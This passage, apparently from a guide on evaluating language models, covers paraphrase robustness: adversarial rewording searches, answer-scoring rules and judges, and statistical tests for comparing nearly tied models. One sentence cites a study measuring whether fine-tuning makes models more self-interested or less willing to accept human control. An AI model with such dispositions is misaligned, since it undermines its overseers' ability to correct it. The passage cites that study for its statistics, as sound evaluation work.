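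The filter could also penalise other Llama models if they share the smaller model's weaknesses, but the results show no consistent sign of this. In mathematics, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen3-30B had almost the same accuracy (93.4% and 93.5%), and the Llama model's accuracy varied slightly more across wordings (about 7.4 points against 6.1). In general knowledge, Llama-3.1-70B scored 86.9% and Qwen3-30B scored 86.6%, and the Llama model's accuracy varied slightly less (10.7 points against 11.4).

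An evaluator who needs to focus on unstable questions can use several models from families unrelated to either model under test to find them. The result then applies only to those questions, so the report should also give results for a random sample of the full benchmark.

### Searching until a model fails

Some methods search for rewordings that make a particular model fail. In Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, one language model rewrites a problem that the target model has solved, and another checks whether the meaning is intact and whether the target's new answer is wrong. If the target still succeeds, the rewriter uses this feedback to try again. The main experiment allowed up to 15 attempts per problem and stopped at the target's first failure.

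The failure rate rises with a longer search. On GSM8K, LLaMA-3-8B failed on 64% of the problems it had originally solved and Gemma-2-2B on 78%. With up to 50 attempts, the rates rose to 88% and 97%, so the gap shrank from 14 points to 9. A longer search also makes it more likely that the checker will accept a faulty rewording. If 3% of the rewordings that pass the check change the correct answer, the chance that at least one accepted rewording does so is 37% after 15 and 78% after 50.

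DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 83.2% and 81.6% on the original MATH-500 problems. The search found rewordings that made the DeepSeek model fail on 63% of the problems it had solved and the Qwen model on 46%. This difference is too large to be due to chance, but the two models faced different rewordings, which another Qwen model wrote and checked. The difference could reflect the DeepSeek model's greater sensitivity to wording, the Qwen rewriter's style, or both.

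A paraphrase generator trained against one model can still bias the comparison when every model is tested with it. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep the meaning but make Qwen2.5-3B answer incorrectly, then used it to test other models. On SimpleQuestions, the dataset used in training, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B had nearly the same original accuracy, 21.3% and 21.5%. Among the questions each had originally answered correctly, Qwen2.5-3B failed at least one of five paraphrases on 86.7% and Qwen3-4B on 75.7%.

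This 11-point gap probably exists partly because the generator learned Qwen2.5-3B's weaknesses. On TruthfulQA, which was not used in training, the two failure rates were almost equal, at 87.0% and 87.1%. Using a smaller version of the generator also reduced the gap on SimpleQuestions to 3 points.

A targeted search helps a developer find and fix one model's failures. To compare two models, an evaluator can run an equally long search against each and then test both on all the rewordings found. The evaluator should report the results separately for the two sets, because each model will tend to do worse on the rewordings chosen to make it fail. Even then, a model that does better on these deliberately difficult rewordings won't necessarily do better on ordinary ones.

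### Fixing the set before the models answer

For a general comparison, the evaluator should use the same rewordings for both models and choose them without reference to either model's answers. The writers should be at least two language models from different families, unrelated to the models under test, and each should reword every question. Yuan and colleagues gave each question to one randomly chosen writer. This also mixes styles, but if every writer rewords every question, the evaluator can compare writers on the same questions, so differences in question difficulty don't affect the comparison.

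Human writers should reword at least a random subset of the questions. If the gap between the two models is similar on the human and model-written versions, the result is less likely to be an artefact of who wrote them. If the gaps differ, the human versions are probably the better guide to ordinary use, provided the writers resemble the intended users.

The evaluator also needs to decide in advance which kinds of rewording to include and how much weight to give each. If the goal is to predict performance for a particular group of users, each kind's weight should be proportional to how often it occurs in their requests. Otherwise, equal weights are a reasonable default. To calculate the weighted accuracy, the evaluator multiplies the accuracy on each kind by its weight and adds the results.

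The all-correct share has no such weights, because a single failure counts in full whatever kind of rewording caused it. Adding five versions with typos to two paraphrases could make it mainly a measure of robustness to typos. The evaluator can calculate the share separately for each kind, with the same number of rewordings in each, or choose wordings at random according to the weights and calculate Reliable@*k*.

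The report should give both models' results for each kind of rewording and each writer, even if the main result is a single weighted figure. If the ranking depends on the weights, the report should also state the weight at which the models tie, so that readers can judge which side of that point their own use falls on.

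## When the scoring rule creates the difference

An evaluator needs a rule for marking each reply right or wrong. If a rewording leads one model to give the same answer in a form that the rule marks wrong, that model looks less robust.

### Three ways to score an answer

Log-likelihood scoring doesn't require the model to write anything. The evaluator computes the probability that the model assigns to each answer option as the continuation of the question, and counts the most probable option as its answer. The score of option *a* after question *q* is

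log P(*a* | *q*) = sum, over the tokens of *a*, of log P(token | *q* and the earlier tokens).

When the options are letters, the evaluator often compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. If the model would normally begin with "The answer is", all four letters are improbable at that point, and their ranking may have little to do with the letter it would eventually give. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a Qwen3 model got 77.2% of 1,000 MMLU questions right when it wrote its answers, but 21.1% when the evaluator scored the first letter inside a chat format. The same kind of gap was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 points for Mistral-7B, so two such models that tie on written answers could differ by 11 points when scored on the first letter.

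Rule-based extraction searches a model's free-form reply for a fixed pattern. *Inference for Reasoning Models* applied three such rules to the same 1,319 replies to GSM8K questions. Accuracy was 90.4% when the rule took the last number, 87.9% when it took the number after a special marker, and 54.6% when it looked for phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equals sign, a rule that sometimes picked up intermediate results. Comparing the extracted answer with the key can also go wrong. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, one model scored 0.3% when its answer had to match the key exactly and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match.

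The third method uses another language model as a judge. It receives the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply matches the correct answer. A judge can recognise an answer in many forms, but it makes mistakes.

### Twelve templates under two scoring methods

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that sensitivity to prompts is largely an artefact of rigid scoring. The researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. They used GPT-4o to reword the instructions, and for multiple-choice questions the templates also changed the answer format, for example from "[A]" to "Option 1". The questions stayed the same, so the study doesn't directly test robustness to reworded questions.

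On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the rigid method was log-likelihood scoring, which the team ran on the four open models. Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. Guessing among four options would give 25%. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points with log-likelihood scoring and 0.5 points with the judge.

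The ranking of the models also became more stable. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates.

| Benchmark | Log-likelihood, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The last column makes the judge look better than it is. On ARC-Challenge, the three commercial models scored 94% to 96% and the open ones 83% to 90%, so including the commercial models adds many pairs whose scores are too far apart for their order to change. On GPQA Diamond, the order of the four open models was still quite unstable.

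Even an average correlation of 0.92 is weak evidence about tied models, because it could occur if the order of the one nearly tied pair were unreliable. On ARC-Challenge, that pair was Llama-3.1 and Ministral, with average scores of 82.6% and 83.5%. If these two swapped places on 3 of the 12 templates and the other models kept their ranks, the average correlation would be 0.92.

A scoring rule can also fix this problem without a judge. On MATH, Hua and colleagues used a rule that extracts the final answer and checks with algebra software whether it equals the answer key. The rank correlation was 0.96 with both this rule and the judge.

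The multiple-choice comparison also changed both what was scored and how, because the judge read written replies while log-likelihood scoring used the options' probabilities. It shows that log-likelihood scoring can be very unstable, but not how many correct replies an extraction rule would have missed. To measure that, an evaluator would need to score the same saved replies with both the judge and an extraction rule.

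### Stable averages with changes on single questions

For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues also had three students hand-mark one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of questions overall, ranging from 88% on SimpleQA to 52% on GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness.

But the same figures mean that the template changed the outcome on 27% of questions, and on 48% of those in GPQA Diamond. On ARC-Challenge, 7 of the 50 questions had mixed results, although Gemma-2's average accuracy hardly changed. People marked these answers, so rigid scoring can't explain the changes.

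The paper also reports kappa values across templates of 0.67 to 0.79 on the six benchmarks, which it describes as high agreement. For right-or-wrong marks under 12 templates, kappa converts directly into the share of variance that lies within questions, which Romanou and colleagues call the brittleness score:

within-question share = (1 − kappa) × 11 ÷ 12.

This gives 19% to 30%, some of which is probably due to guessing, especially on GPQA Diamond. A model that guessed randomly among four options under each of the 12 templates would get the same result every time in only about 3% of cases.

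The evidence therefore supports the claim that rigid scoring exaggerates changes in average accuracy. But results on many individual questions still changed, so it doesn't support the broader claim that sensitivity is mostly an artefact of scoring. Unreadable answers can't explain the differences between near-tied models in the October study by Faghih and colleagues, which kept a wording only if the scorers could grade every model's answer.

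### Scoring errors that favour one model

A scoring error matters most for a comparison when it affects the two models unequally. If we call the accuracy that a model loses to the scoring rule its format loss,

gap under the rule = gap in correct answers + (format loss of B − format loss of A),

where both gaps are A minus B. Equal losses leave the gap unchanged, even when they are large. Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026), in *The IOL-AI Challenge*, describe a contest on linguistics problems in which the best entry scored 19.8, compared with 9.4 for the organisers' own entry using the same Qwen model. They credit such gains to decoding and output handling, so part of the lower score may have been format loss.

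Rule-based scoring lowered some models' measured accuracy far more than others' in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 36 models to end every reply with "Final answer:" and the answer. They then compared the rule's scores with labels from a strong language model, which agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, the rule understated Qwen-3 32B's accuracy by 23.8 points and overstated Gemma-3 27B's by 0.1, so it would have scored them about 24 points apart even if they had been equally accurate. Nearly all of Qwen's loss came from answers that the rule found but failed to match with the key. On open mathematics problems, Llama-3 70B lost 30.4 points, mostly because the rule couldn't find a final answer.

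Format problems can affect a test of robustness even when they are rare. According to *ABCD* (2026), the main rules extracted an answer from about 98% of replies to MMLU-Pro for most models. If 2% of replies are unreadable, independently of each other, and each question is asked in five wordings, about 10% of questions will have at least one unreadable reply. *ABCD* assigned a random answer when it found no answer in a reply, which in a test of robustness would produce flips unrelated to the rewording.

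Log-likelihood scoring can create a difference between models trained on the same information. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* trained one model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it, then tested each in its own language. On ARC-Easy, the English model led by 5.3 points under log-likelihood scoring, but when both models wrote their answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%. The written test was much harder for these small models and could have hidden a modest difference, though it showed no sign of the 5-point lead.

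The paper's method, ParaEval, paraphrases every answer option and gives each option the score of its most probable wording. This reduced the average gap across benchmarks from more than 2 points to less than 1. ParaEval is useful for testing whether a model knows something in at least one wording. It isn't suitable as the main measure of robustness, because it removes some of the sensitivity that the experiment is meant to detect.

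### An extra sentence before the letter

Suppose two models take a test of 100 multiple-choice questions, each with four rewordings. Both choose the correct option for the same 80 questions in every wording, and a wrong option for the other 20. Model M always replies with just the letter. Model N also replies with just the letter in the benchmark wording, but for 40 of the 80 questions, it answers one rewording with a full sentence, such as "Copper conducts electricity, so the answer is B." The strict rule accepts only single-letter replies.

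| | Model M, strict rule | Model N, strict rule | Both models, by chosen option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline score | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy on rewordings | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| All-correct share | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Conditional flip rate | 0% | 50% | 0% |

The two models choose the same options, but under the strict rule, Model N's all-correct share is half of Model M's. A rule that takes the first standalone capital letter as the answer would accept many of the replies that the strict rule rejects, but its mistakes could be harder to notice. It would record "A metal such as copper conducts electricity, so the answer is B" as A, which would look to the evaluator like an ordinary wrong answer rather than a format problem.

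The extra sentence makes no difference to a person reading the reply, but software that expects a single letter may fail. The evaluator should therefore report format and correctness separately.

### Unusable output and wrong answers

Several 2026 studies found that rewording a request often changes the form of the output. In *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, Liu and Meng (2026) tested five small models on 150 requests with five rewordings each. When the original asked for a bare label or a single choice, only about 22% of replies to the rewordings contained the correct label. The paper describes the other 78% as falling outside the set of possible answers. That leaves no room for ordinary wrong labels, so the 78% may include them. The figure is also evidence of a fault in the models only if the rewordings kept the instruction to give a bare label.

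*Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (Maiti and Chowdhury, 2026) measured format and content separately. Eight open models sorted 4,000 news articles into four categories and had to reply in JSON. The researchers reworded the instruction three ways and ran every version three times. The table shows the results for the first rewording.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
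|---|---|---|
| Replies with valid JSON, original instruction | 98.6% | 97.1% |
| Replies with valid JSON, reworded instruction | 31.2% | 96.0% |
| Same category under both instructions | 94.1% | 91.8% |

Scoring with a program that reads only valid JSON would make Mistral look far more robust than Qwen, but Qwen's choice of category was slightly more stable. Random variation between runs can't explain Qwen's failures to produce valid JSON when the instruction was paraphrased, because for 98.4% of articles it produced valid JSON in all three runs of the original instruction.

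Qwen may have produced less valid JSON because two of the rewordings dropped a requirement. The original instructions ask for one field to be "a list" of phrases from the article. The first and third rewordings leave out the word "list", and Qwen's rate of valid JSON fell to 31% with both. It stayed at 98% with the second, which keeps the word. In the failed reply printed in the paper, Qwen gives the phrases without the brackets that would make them a list. The missing word doesn't explain every result, since Llama-3-8B's rate fell to 28% with the second rewording and stayed at 96% with the third.

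Translation into Lean, the proof-checking language, allows a similar separation, because a program can check whether the output compiles, meaning that Lean accepts it as well formed. Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026), in *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, gave models theorems in their original and reworded forms. On undergraduate theorems, the overall rates hardly moved:

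| | GPT-5.4 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Originals that compiled | 11.7% | 12.3% |
| Rewordings that compiled | 11.4% | 12.0% |
| Pairs in which both compiled | 9.7% | 6.8% |
| Pairs in which only one compiled | about 4% | about 11% |

The two models were nearly tied on average, but rewording changed whether the output compiled almost three times as often for o4-mini as for the other model. This difference is only suggestive, because some theorems had several rewordings and so the pairs aren't independent. When the outputs for both wordings compiled, they were almost identical in structure, with a median similarity of at least 0.94 out of 1 for every commercial model tested. Rewording therefore seems to affect whether the code compiles more than what it means, although the comparison can't include translations that failed to compile.

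An earlier study, *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025), found changes in both compilation and closeness to a reference translation. It measured closeness by text overlap, which can change while the meaning stays the same.

Compiling doesn't show that a translation is correct either. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) required a translation to compile and two judges from different model families to agree that its meaning was right. This combined test matched the majority of human reviewers in 91.5% of cases. When an agent could use Lean's error messages, more of its translations compiled, but nearly half of the gain failed the judges' test of meaning.

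### Errors made by the judge

Judges are also sensitive to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rewording the judging instruction lowered agreement, beyond rerun noise, by an average of 18.1 percentage points when judges rated a summary's coherence and 5.7 points when they judged whether a statement was true. These judges had no answer key. Comparing a reply with a known answer is easier, so the effect is probably smaller in a paraphrase experiment, but the evaluator should still use one fixed judging instruction.

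The choice of judge can also change how robust a model looks. Hua and colleagues scored the ARC-Challenge answers with both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The standard deviation across templates was nearly the same under both judges for six of the seven models, but for the seventh, Gemini 2.0 Flash, it was 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini was the judge and 2.0 points when Gemini judged its own answers. A single template on which the Gemini judge wrongly rejected about 7% of the answers would be enough to cause this difference.

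A weak judge model can be less accurate than a simple rule. In tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, the rule marked 89% of ARC-Challenge replies correctly, while the smallest Qwen-3 model managed 50% and the 14-billion-parameter version 99%. As with faulty rewordings, even a 1% error rate accumulates when a question counts as correct only if the reply to every wording is marked correct. A judge that is biased against one model's style will reject that model's answers more often, and adding questions won't remove the bias.

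### A scoring protocol

The evaluator can prevent most of these problems by separating the collection of replies from the scoring.

1. Put the same format instruction, word for word, after every wording of every question. Reword only the question.
2. Save each reply in full, along with the reason the model stopped. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a limit of 256 tokens cut off 59% of one model's GSM8K replies and reduced its accuracy to 52%, compared with 93% at a limit of 1,024.
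3. Record format and correctness separately. A reply can be usable or unusable, and its answer can be right, wrong or missing. Refusals and cut-off replies need their own codes.
4. Score every saved reply with two methods, such as a strict extraction rule and a judge that has the answer key. For mathematics, algebra software can replace the judge or provide a third check. The judge shouldn't be one of the models under test.
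5. Hide the model's name and the rewording from the judge. Always show it the benchmark wording, the correct answer and the reply, and mix the replies from both models in random order.
6. Have a person check every reply on which the two methods disagree, also without knowing which model or wording produced it.
7. Check a random sample of the agreements too, because both methods can make the same mistake. If a person finds no errors in 100 of them, the true error rate is probably below 3%.

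Even when the models' names are hidden, a judge may recognise or favour one of them because of its style. The evaluator can look for this by comparing how often the human reviewer overturns the judge's verdicts for each model.

The evaluator should also decide how to score missing answers before seeing any results. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) combined a judge with a fallback extraction rule and excluded replies from which neither could extract an answer. This removed only 71 of 102,048 replies, too few to matter. If exclusions are more common, they can favour a model whose replies are unreadable on the wordings it handles worst. Counting missing answers as wrong is safer, provided the human reviewer has confirmed that the reply contains no answer.

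The main robustness result should use the corrected marks for content, with the share of usable replies for each model and wording reported next to it. If one model leads under the strict rule but not on content, the models differ in how well they follow format instructions. That may matter to a developer, but it isn't evidence that the leading model's answers depend less on how people phrase their questions.

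## Planning a comparison with 150 questions

Two hypothetical models, U and V, each answer 120 of 150 benchmark questions correctly. Each question is asked in its benchmark wording and five rewordings, so each model gives 900 answers. Before the run, the evaluator has to decide what to test and work out how small a difference in robustness 150 questions can reveal.

### What the tie establishes

The 150 questions are a sample of all the questions that could have been on the test, so two models with equal scores may still differ in ability. The standard error of the difference between their scores is

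√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × (1 − *r*) ÷ 150),

where *r* is the correlation between the two models' marks. It is high if the models succeed on mostly the same questions. If *r* is 0, as if the models had taken unrelated tests, the 95% margin is about 9 points. If *r* is 0.5, the margin is 6.4 points, so V could still be 6 points better than U, or 6 points worse.

A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable guess. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compared many pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference between their marks is usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is a model's accuracy. A correlation of 0.5 gives exactly that variance. At this correlation, only one model is right on 24 of the 150 questions, 12 for each model. After running both models, the evaluator can count these questions instead of guessing the correlation. If the count is *d* and the scores tie exactly, the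 margin is 1.96 × √*d* ÷ 150.

Two models with the same score rarely get exactly the same questions right. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between language models and their compressed versions. The scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right.

Two models chosen from a leaderboard because their scores tie may still differ in true accuracy. Suppose the true differences between candidate pairs have a standard deviation of 5 points, and a test of 150 questions measures each difference with a standard error of 3.3 points. Among the pairs that tie exactly, the true difference still has a standard deviation of 2.7 points, and more than a quarter of these pairs differ by over 3 points. If one model then does worse on rewordings, the reason may be that it was less accurate to begin with,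 not that it is less robust to paraphrase. It is better to choose the pair using results from a large benchmark and then compare the models on 150 other questions. If they score 118 and 123 on those, the evaluator should keep the pair and report both scores, because dropping questions until the scores match would create a new accidental tie.

### Why 900 answers are worth about 200

A model that gets one wording of a question right will probably get the others right too, so six answers to one question give less information than answers to six questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) introduced clustered standard errors, a standard remedy in the social sciences, to language model evaluation. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

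For *m* wordings per question, the loss of information depends on the within-question correlation ρ, the correlation between a model's marks on two wordings of the same question. The number of answers has to be divided by the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ.

With six wordings of each question and a correlation of ρ = 0.7 between answers to the same question, the design effect is 4.5, so the 900 answers have an effective sample size of 900 ÷ 4.5 = 200. For a model with 80% accuracy, this correlation means that if it answers one wording correctly, it has a 94% chance of answering another wording of that question correctly, compared with 24% if it gets the first one wrong.

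The correlation of 0.7 is an assumption, but *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports a similar value. Qiu tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each school mathematics problem, and estimated a correlation of 0.74 between variants of one template. Across draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. These variants aren't paraphrases, and the correlation can be much lower elsewhere. Miller's figures for MGSM, which has the same 250 problems in ten languages, imply only about 0.28. A small pilot with the actual rewordings would give a better estimate.

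The variance of a model's paraphrase accuracy with *n* questions shows why more rewordings can't replace more questions:

variance = *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ *m*).

Adding wordings shrinks only the second term in the bracket. With 150 questions and ρ = 0.7, going from six wordings to twenty raises the effective sample size from 200 independent answers to 210, and adding more can't raise it above 214. Doubling the questions to 300, with six wordings each, raises it to 400.

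### What pairing and averaging add

Rewordings are more useful for comparing two models, because part of the variation between questions cancels out when both answer the same ones. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* illustrates this with models that have about 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

| Analysis | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 points |
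| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers per problem | 2 to 4 points |

These are the smallest observed differences that count as significant. If the true difference is exactly that large, the experiment will miss it half the time. The true difference has to be about 1.4 times that size for the experiment to detect it 80% of the time.

HumanEval's averages come from repeated answers to the same prompt, while U and V's come from different wordings. If their luck with particular wordings is unrelated, and *r* is 0.5 and ρ is 0.7 as before, then 60% of the variance in a one-wording comparison comes from the wording and 40% from the choice of questions. The standard error of the difference in paraphrase accuracy is

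√((0.064 + 0.096 ÷ *m*) ÷ 150),

which is 3.3 points for one wording, 2.3 for six and 2.1 for an unlimited number. An evaluator who treated the 900 answers as independent would calculate 1.3 points instead of 2.3 and find a significant difference between equally accurate models about 26% of the time.

Under the same split, if V is truly 4 points more accurate than U and they tied by chance, we would expect about 2.4 of those points to reappear on rewordings of the same questions, and all 4 on new questions. The evaluator should therefore report the gap in paraphrase accuracy next to any gap in the all-correct share. If both measures favour the same model, some of its apparent robustness may be due to greater ability.

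### Testing the all-correct share

The all-correct share is a good main measure here because it requires both correctness and consistency. Each model gets one mark per question, for whether it answered all six wordings correctly, so clustering within questions is no longer a problem. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | V right in all six | V wrong at least once | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| U right in all six | 82 | 23 | 105 |
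| U wrong at least once | 8 | 37 | 45 |
| Total | 90 | 60 | 150 |

U's all-correct share is 70% and V's is 60%. McNemar's test uses only the 31 discordant questions, those on which exactly one model was right every time. Of these, 23 favour U and 8 favour V. If the models were equally robust by this measure, each discordant question would be equally likely to favour either model, and the chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be 1.1%.

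With *b* questions favouring U and *c* favouring V, the standard error of the gap is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*,

which is 3.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 17 points. The data are good evidence that U is ahead but leave the size of its lead very uncertain. The conditional flip rates are 12.5% for U (15 of 120) and 25% for V (30 of 120). Because the headline scores are tied, they restate the same result.

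The coin-toss calculation is the exact version of the test. An approximate version uses the normal distribution, and the two can disagree in borderline cases. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example with two models 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions, where the approximate p-value was 0.049 and the exact one was 0.054. The evaluator should choose one version in advance, and the exact one is safer with around 30 discordant questions.

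### How many questions the test needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For McNemar's test, it depends on the true gap δ and on the discordance ψ, the share of questions that are discordant. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of questions is approximately

*n* = (1.96 × √ψ + 0.84 × √(ψ − δ²))² ÷ δ².

| Discordant questions | To detect a 10-point gap | To detect a 5-point gap |
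|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77 | 312 |
| 20% | 155 | 626 |
| 30% | 234 | 940 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of questions needed. Kotawala uses a slightly simpler formula, which gives 150 and 621 for 20% discordance. The exact test needs a few more questions than either formula gives.

With 150 questions and 20% discordance, the power is about 79% for a 10-point gap and 28% for a 5-point gap. The first figure is consistent with *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, which calculates that the exact test needs about 30 discordant pairs to detect a 3-to-1 split with 80% power. Here, 20% discordance gives 30 discordant pairs, and a 10-point gap means they split 3 to 1.

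Low power also makes significant results misleading. With 30 discordant questions, the split must be at least 21 to 9 to be significant, which is a gap of 8 points. If the true gap is 5 points, any significant result in the right direction will overestimate it.

The share of questions on which the two models' results differ (the discordance) matters as much as the number of questions, and the evaluator has to guess it or measure it in a pilot. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares two ways of selecting video frames on 200 questions. Of the 35 discordant questions, 18 favored one method and 17 the other, and the smallest gap the test could detect with 80% power was 8.3 points. If only 10 questions had been discordant, the same calculation would give 4.4 points. Two versions of one model usually disagree less often than two unrelated models, so a sample large enough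 to compare two versions may be too small to compare unrelated models.

Sample-size calculators can also lead users to plan for too few questions. Kotawala finds that a paired comparison needs 1,028 questions when the models' accuracies are 65% and 60% and their marks have a correlation of 0.3. Three of five common formulas and tools give 736 for an unpaired test, using a form that counts only one of the two groups. A user who multiplies 736 by 1 − 0.3 to account for pairing gets 515, about half the number needed.

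### Resampling whole questions

McNemar's test works only when each model has a single right-or-wrong mark per question. To compare paraphrase accuracy, the evaluator can average each model's marks within each question, subtract one model's average from the other's, and calculate the standard error from the 150 differences. If every question has the same number of wordings, this is equivalent to Miller's clustered formula.

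A conditional flip rate is harder, because its denominator is the number of questions a model got right and that number would change with a different sample. The evaluator can use a bootstrap that redraws whole questions:

1. Draw 150 questions at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each drawn question, take all twelve answers, six from each model.
3. Calculate the measure for both models and subtract.
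4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

The evaluator should draw whole questions, each with all six wordings, because drawing individual answers would treat the wordings as independent and make the confidence interval too narrow. If several questions share a passage or come from one template, the evaluator should draw them as a group.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses this method in a similar design, with 30 questions in six paraphrases each. It tests whether fine-tuning makes models more self-interested or less willing to accept human control. When a model answered the self-interest questions correctly about 95% of the time, the smallest shift detectable with 30 questions was about 3 points. For models that answered less uniformly, it was 6.5 to 11 points.

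When each question is marked yes or no, the bootstrap and McNemar's test give nearly the same answer because they use almost the same variance, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* shows. Both compare *b* − *c* with roughly √(*b* + *c*), where *b* is the number of questions on which only the first model gets a yes and *c* is the number on which only the second does.

Both normal-theory and bootstrap intervals are somewhat too narrow for small samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated many small benchmarks with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. For a single score, the paper recommends the Wilson interval. For 120 correct answers out of 150, that interval is 72.9% to 85.6%, while the normal interval is 73.6% to 86.4%. For two models on the same questions, the paper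 recommends a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing.

At 150 questions the shortfall is probably small, and it matters mainly when an interval barely excludes zero. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain averages over many questions. This is compatible with the results of Bowyer and colleagues, who also find that the methods converge as the sample grows.

### Dividing a fixed number of answers

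An evaluator who can collect 900 answers per model could ask 900 questions in one wording each, or 150 questions in six wordings each. Spreading the answers over more questions is always better for measuring average accuracy. Under the assumptions above, the standard error of the gap between the models is 2.3 points for 150 questions in six wordings and 1.3 points for 900 questions in one.

However, testing one wording per question can't measure consistency. The next table compares two models that both have 80% accuracy but have within-question correlations of 0.7 and 0.5. It assumes that each model's success rates across questions follow a beta distribution and that the two models' all-correct marks have a correlation of 0.5.

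| Questions × wordings | Expected gap in all-correct share | Standard error | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 × 2 | 3.2 points | 2.1 points | 1.5 |
| 300 × 3 | 5.3 points | 2.6 points | 2.0 |
| 150 × 6 | 9.0 points | 3.9 points | 2.3 |
| 100 × 9 | 11.0 points | 4.9 points | 2.3 |
| 50 × 18 | 14.1 points | 7.0 points | 2.0 |

Extra wordings widen the gap between the models, while fewer questions make the measurement less precise. Six to nine wordings are about the best compromise here, but they give only about 64% power. Using 300 questions in six wordings would raise the power to about 90%.

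Faghih and colleagues' October 2026 study tested a smaller design, which asks half the questions in two wordings each and so uses as many prompts as one ordinary benchmark run. They simulated it by drawing 2,000 subsamples from their data for each model and benchmark. They counted an estimate as successful if it was within 5 points of the full-data value in at least 95% of the subsamples.

On the four benchmarks with 600 or more questions, the design worked for every model, both for estimating average accuracy and for estimating the chance that a model answers both of two wordings correctly. The second estimate succeeded for only 52% of models on TruthfulQA, where half the benchmark was 235 questions, and for 5% on MATH-500, with 53 questions. Half of 150 is 75 questions, so the design would probably fail for a comparison of this size.

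Even the successful subsamples wouldn't be precise enough to compare nearly tied models, because an error of up to 5 points for each model can hide or create a substantial gap. The simulation also understates the error relative to the wider population of questions by about 30%, because it compares each subsample with a set that contains it.

### What a non-significant result means

Suppose the discordant questions had split 19 to 11 instead of 23 to 8. U would lead by 5.3 points with a p-value of 0.20, so the difference would not be significant. But the 95% interval would run from about −2 to 12 points, so U could still be much more robust. Small experiments often give a nonsignificant result even when the models differ.

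To show that two models are about equally robust, the evaluator has to set an equivalence margin before the run. This is the largest gap in robustness that would make no practical difference to the person choosing a model. In the usual equivalence test, the evaluator concludes that the gap is smaller than the margin if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, one for each direction, each at the 5% level.

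With a margin of ±10 points, the 19-to-11 result is still inconclusive because its 90% interval runs from about −1 to 11, which extends past the margin. With 150 questions and 20% discordance, even a 15-to-15 split would give an interval of ±6 points, which is narrow enough to establish equality within 10 points but not within 5.

If the models are truly equal, the number of questions for 80% power with margin *M* is

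*n* = (1.645 + 1.28)² × ψ ÷ *M*².

With 20% discordance, this formula gives 172 questions for a margin of ±10 points and 686 for ±5. Singh uses 0.84 in place of 1.28, which would give 495 questions for the ±5 margin. But when the true difference is zero, the test can fail in either direction, so Singh's formula gives only about 60% power and the published tables understate the number of questions needed.

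Calling the models tied on the original benchmark is also a claim that they are equally accurate. If exactly one model answers correctly on 16% of questions in the benchmark wording, as assumed for U and V, showing with 80% power that two equally accurate models are within 3 points of each other would take about 1,520 questions.

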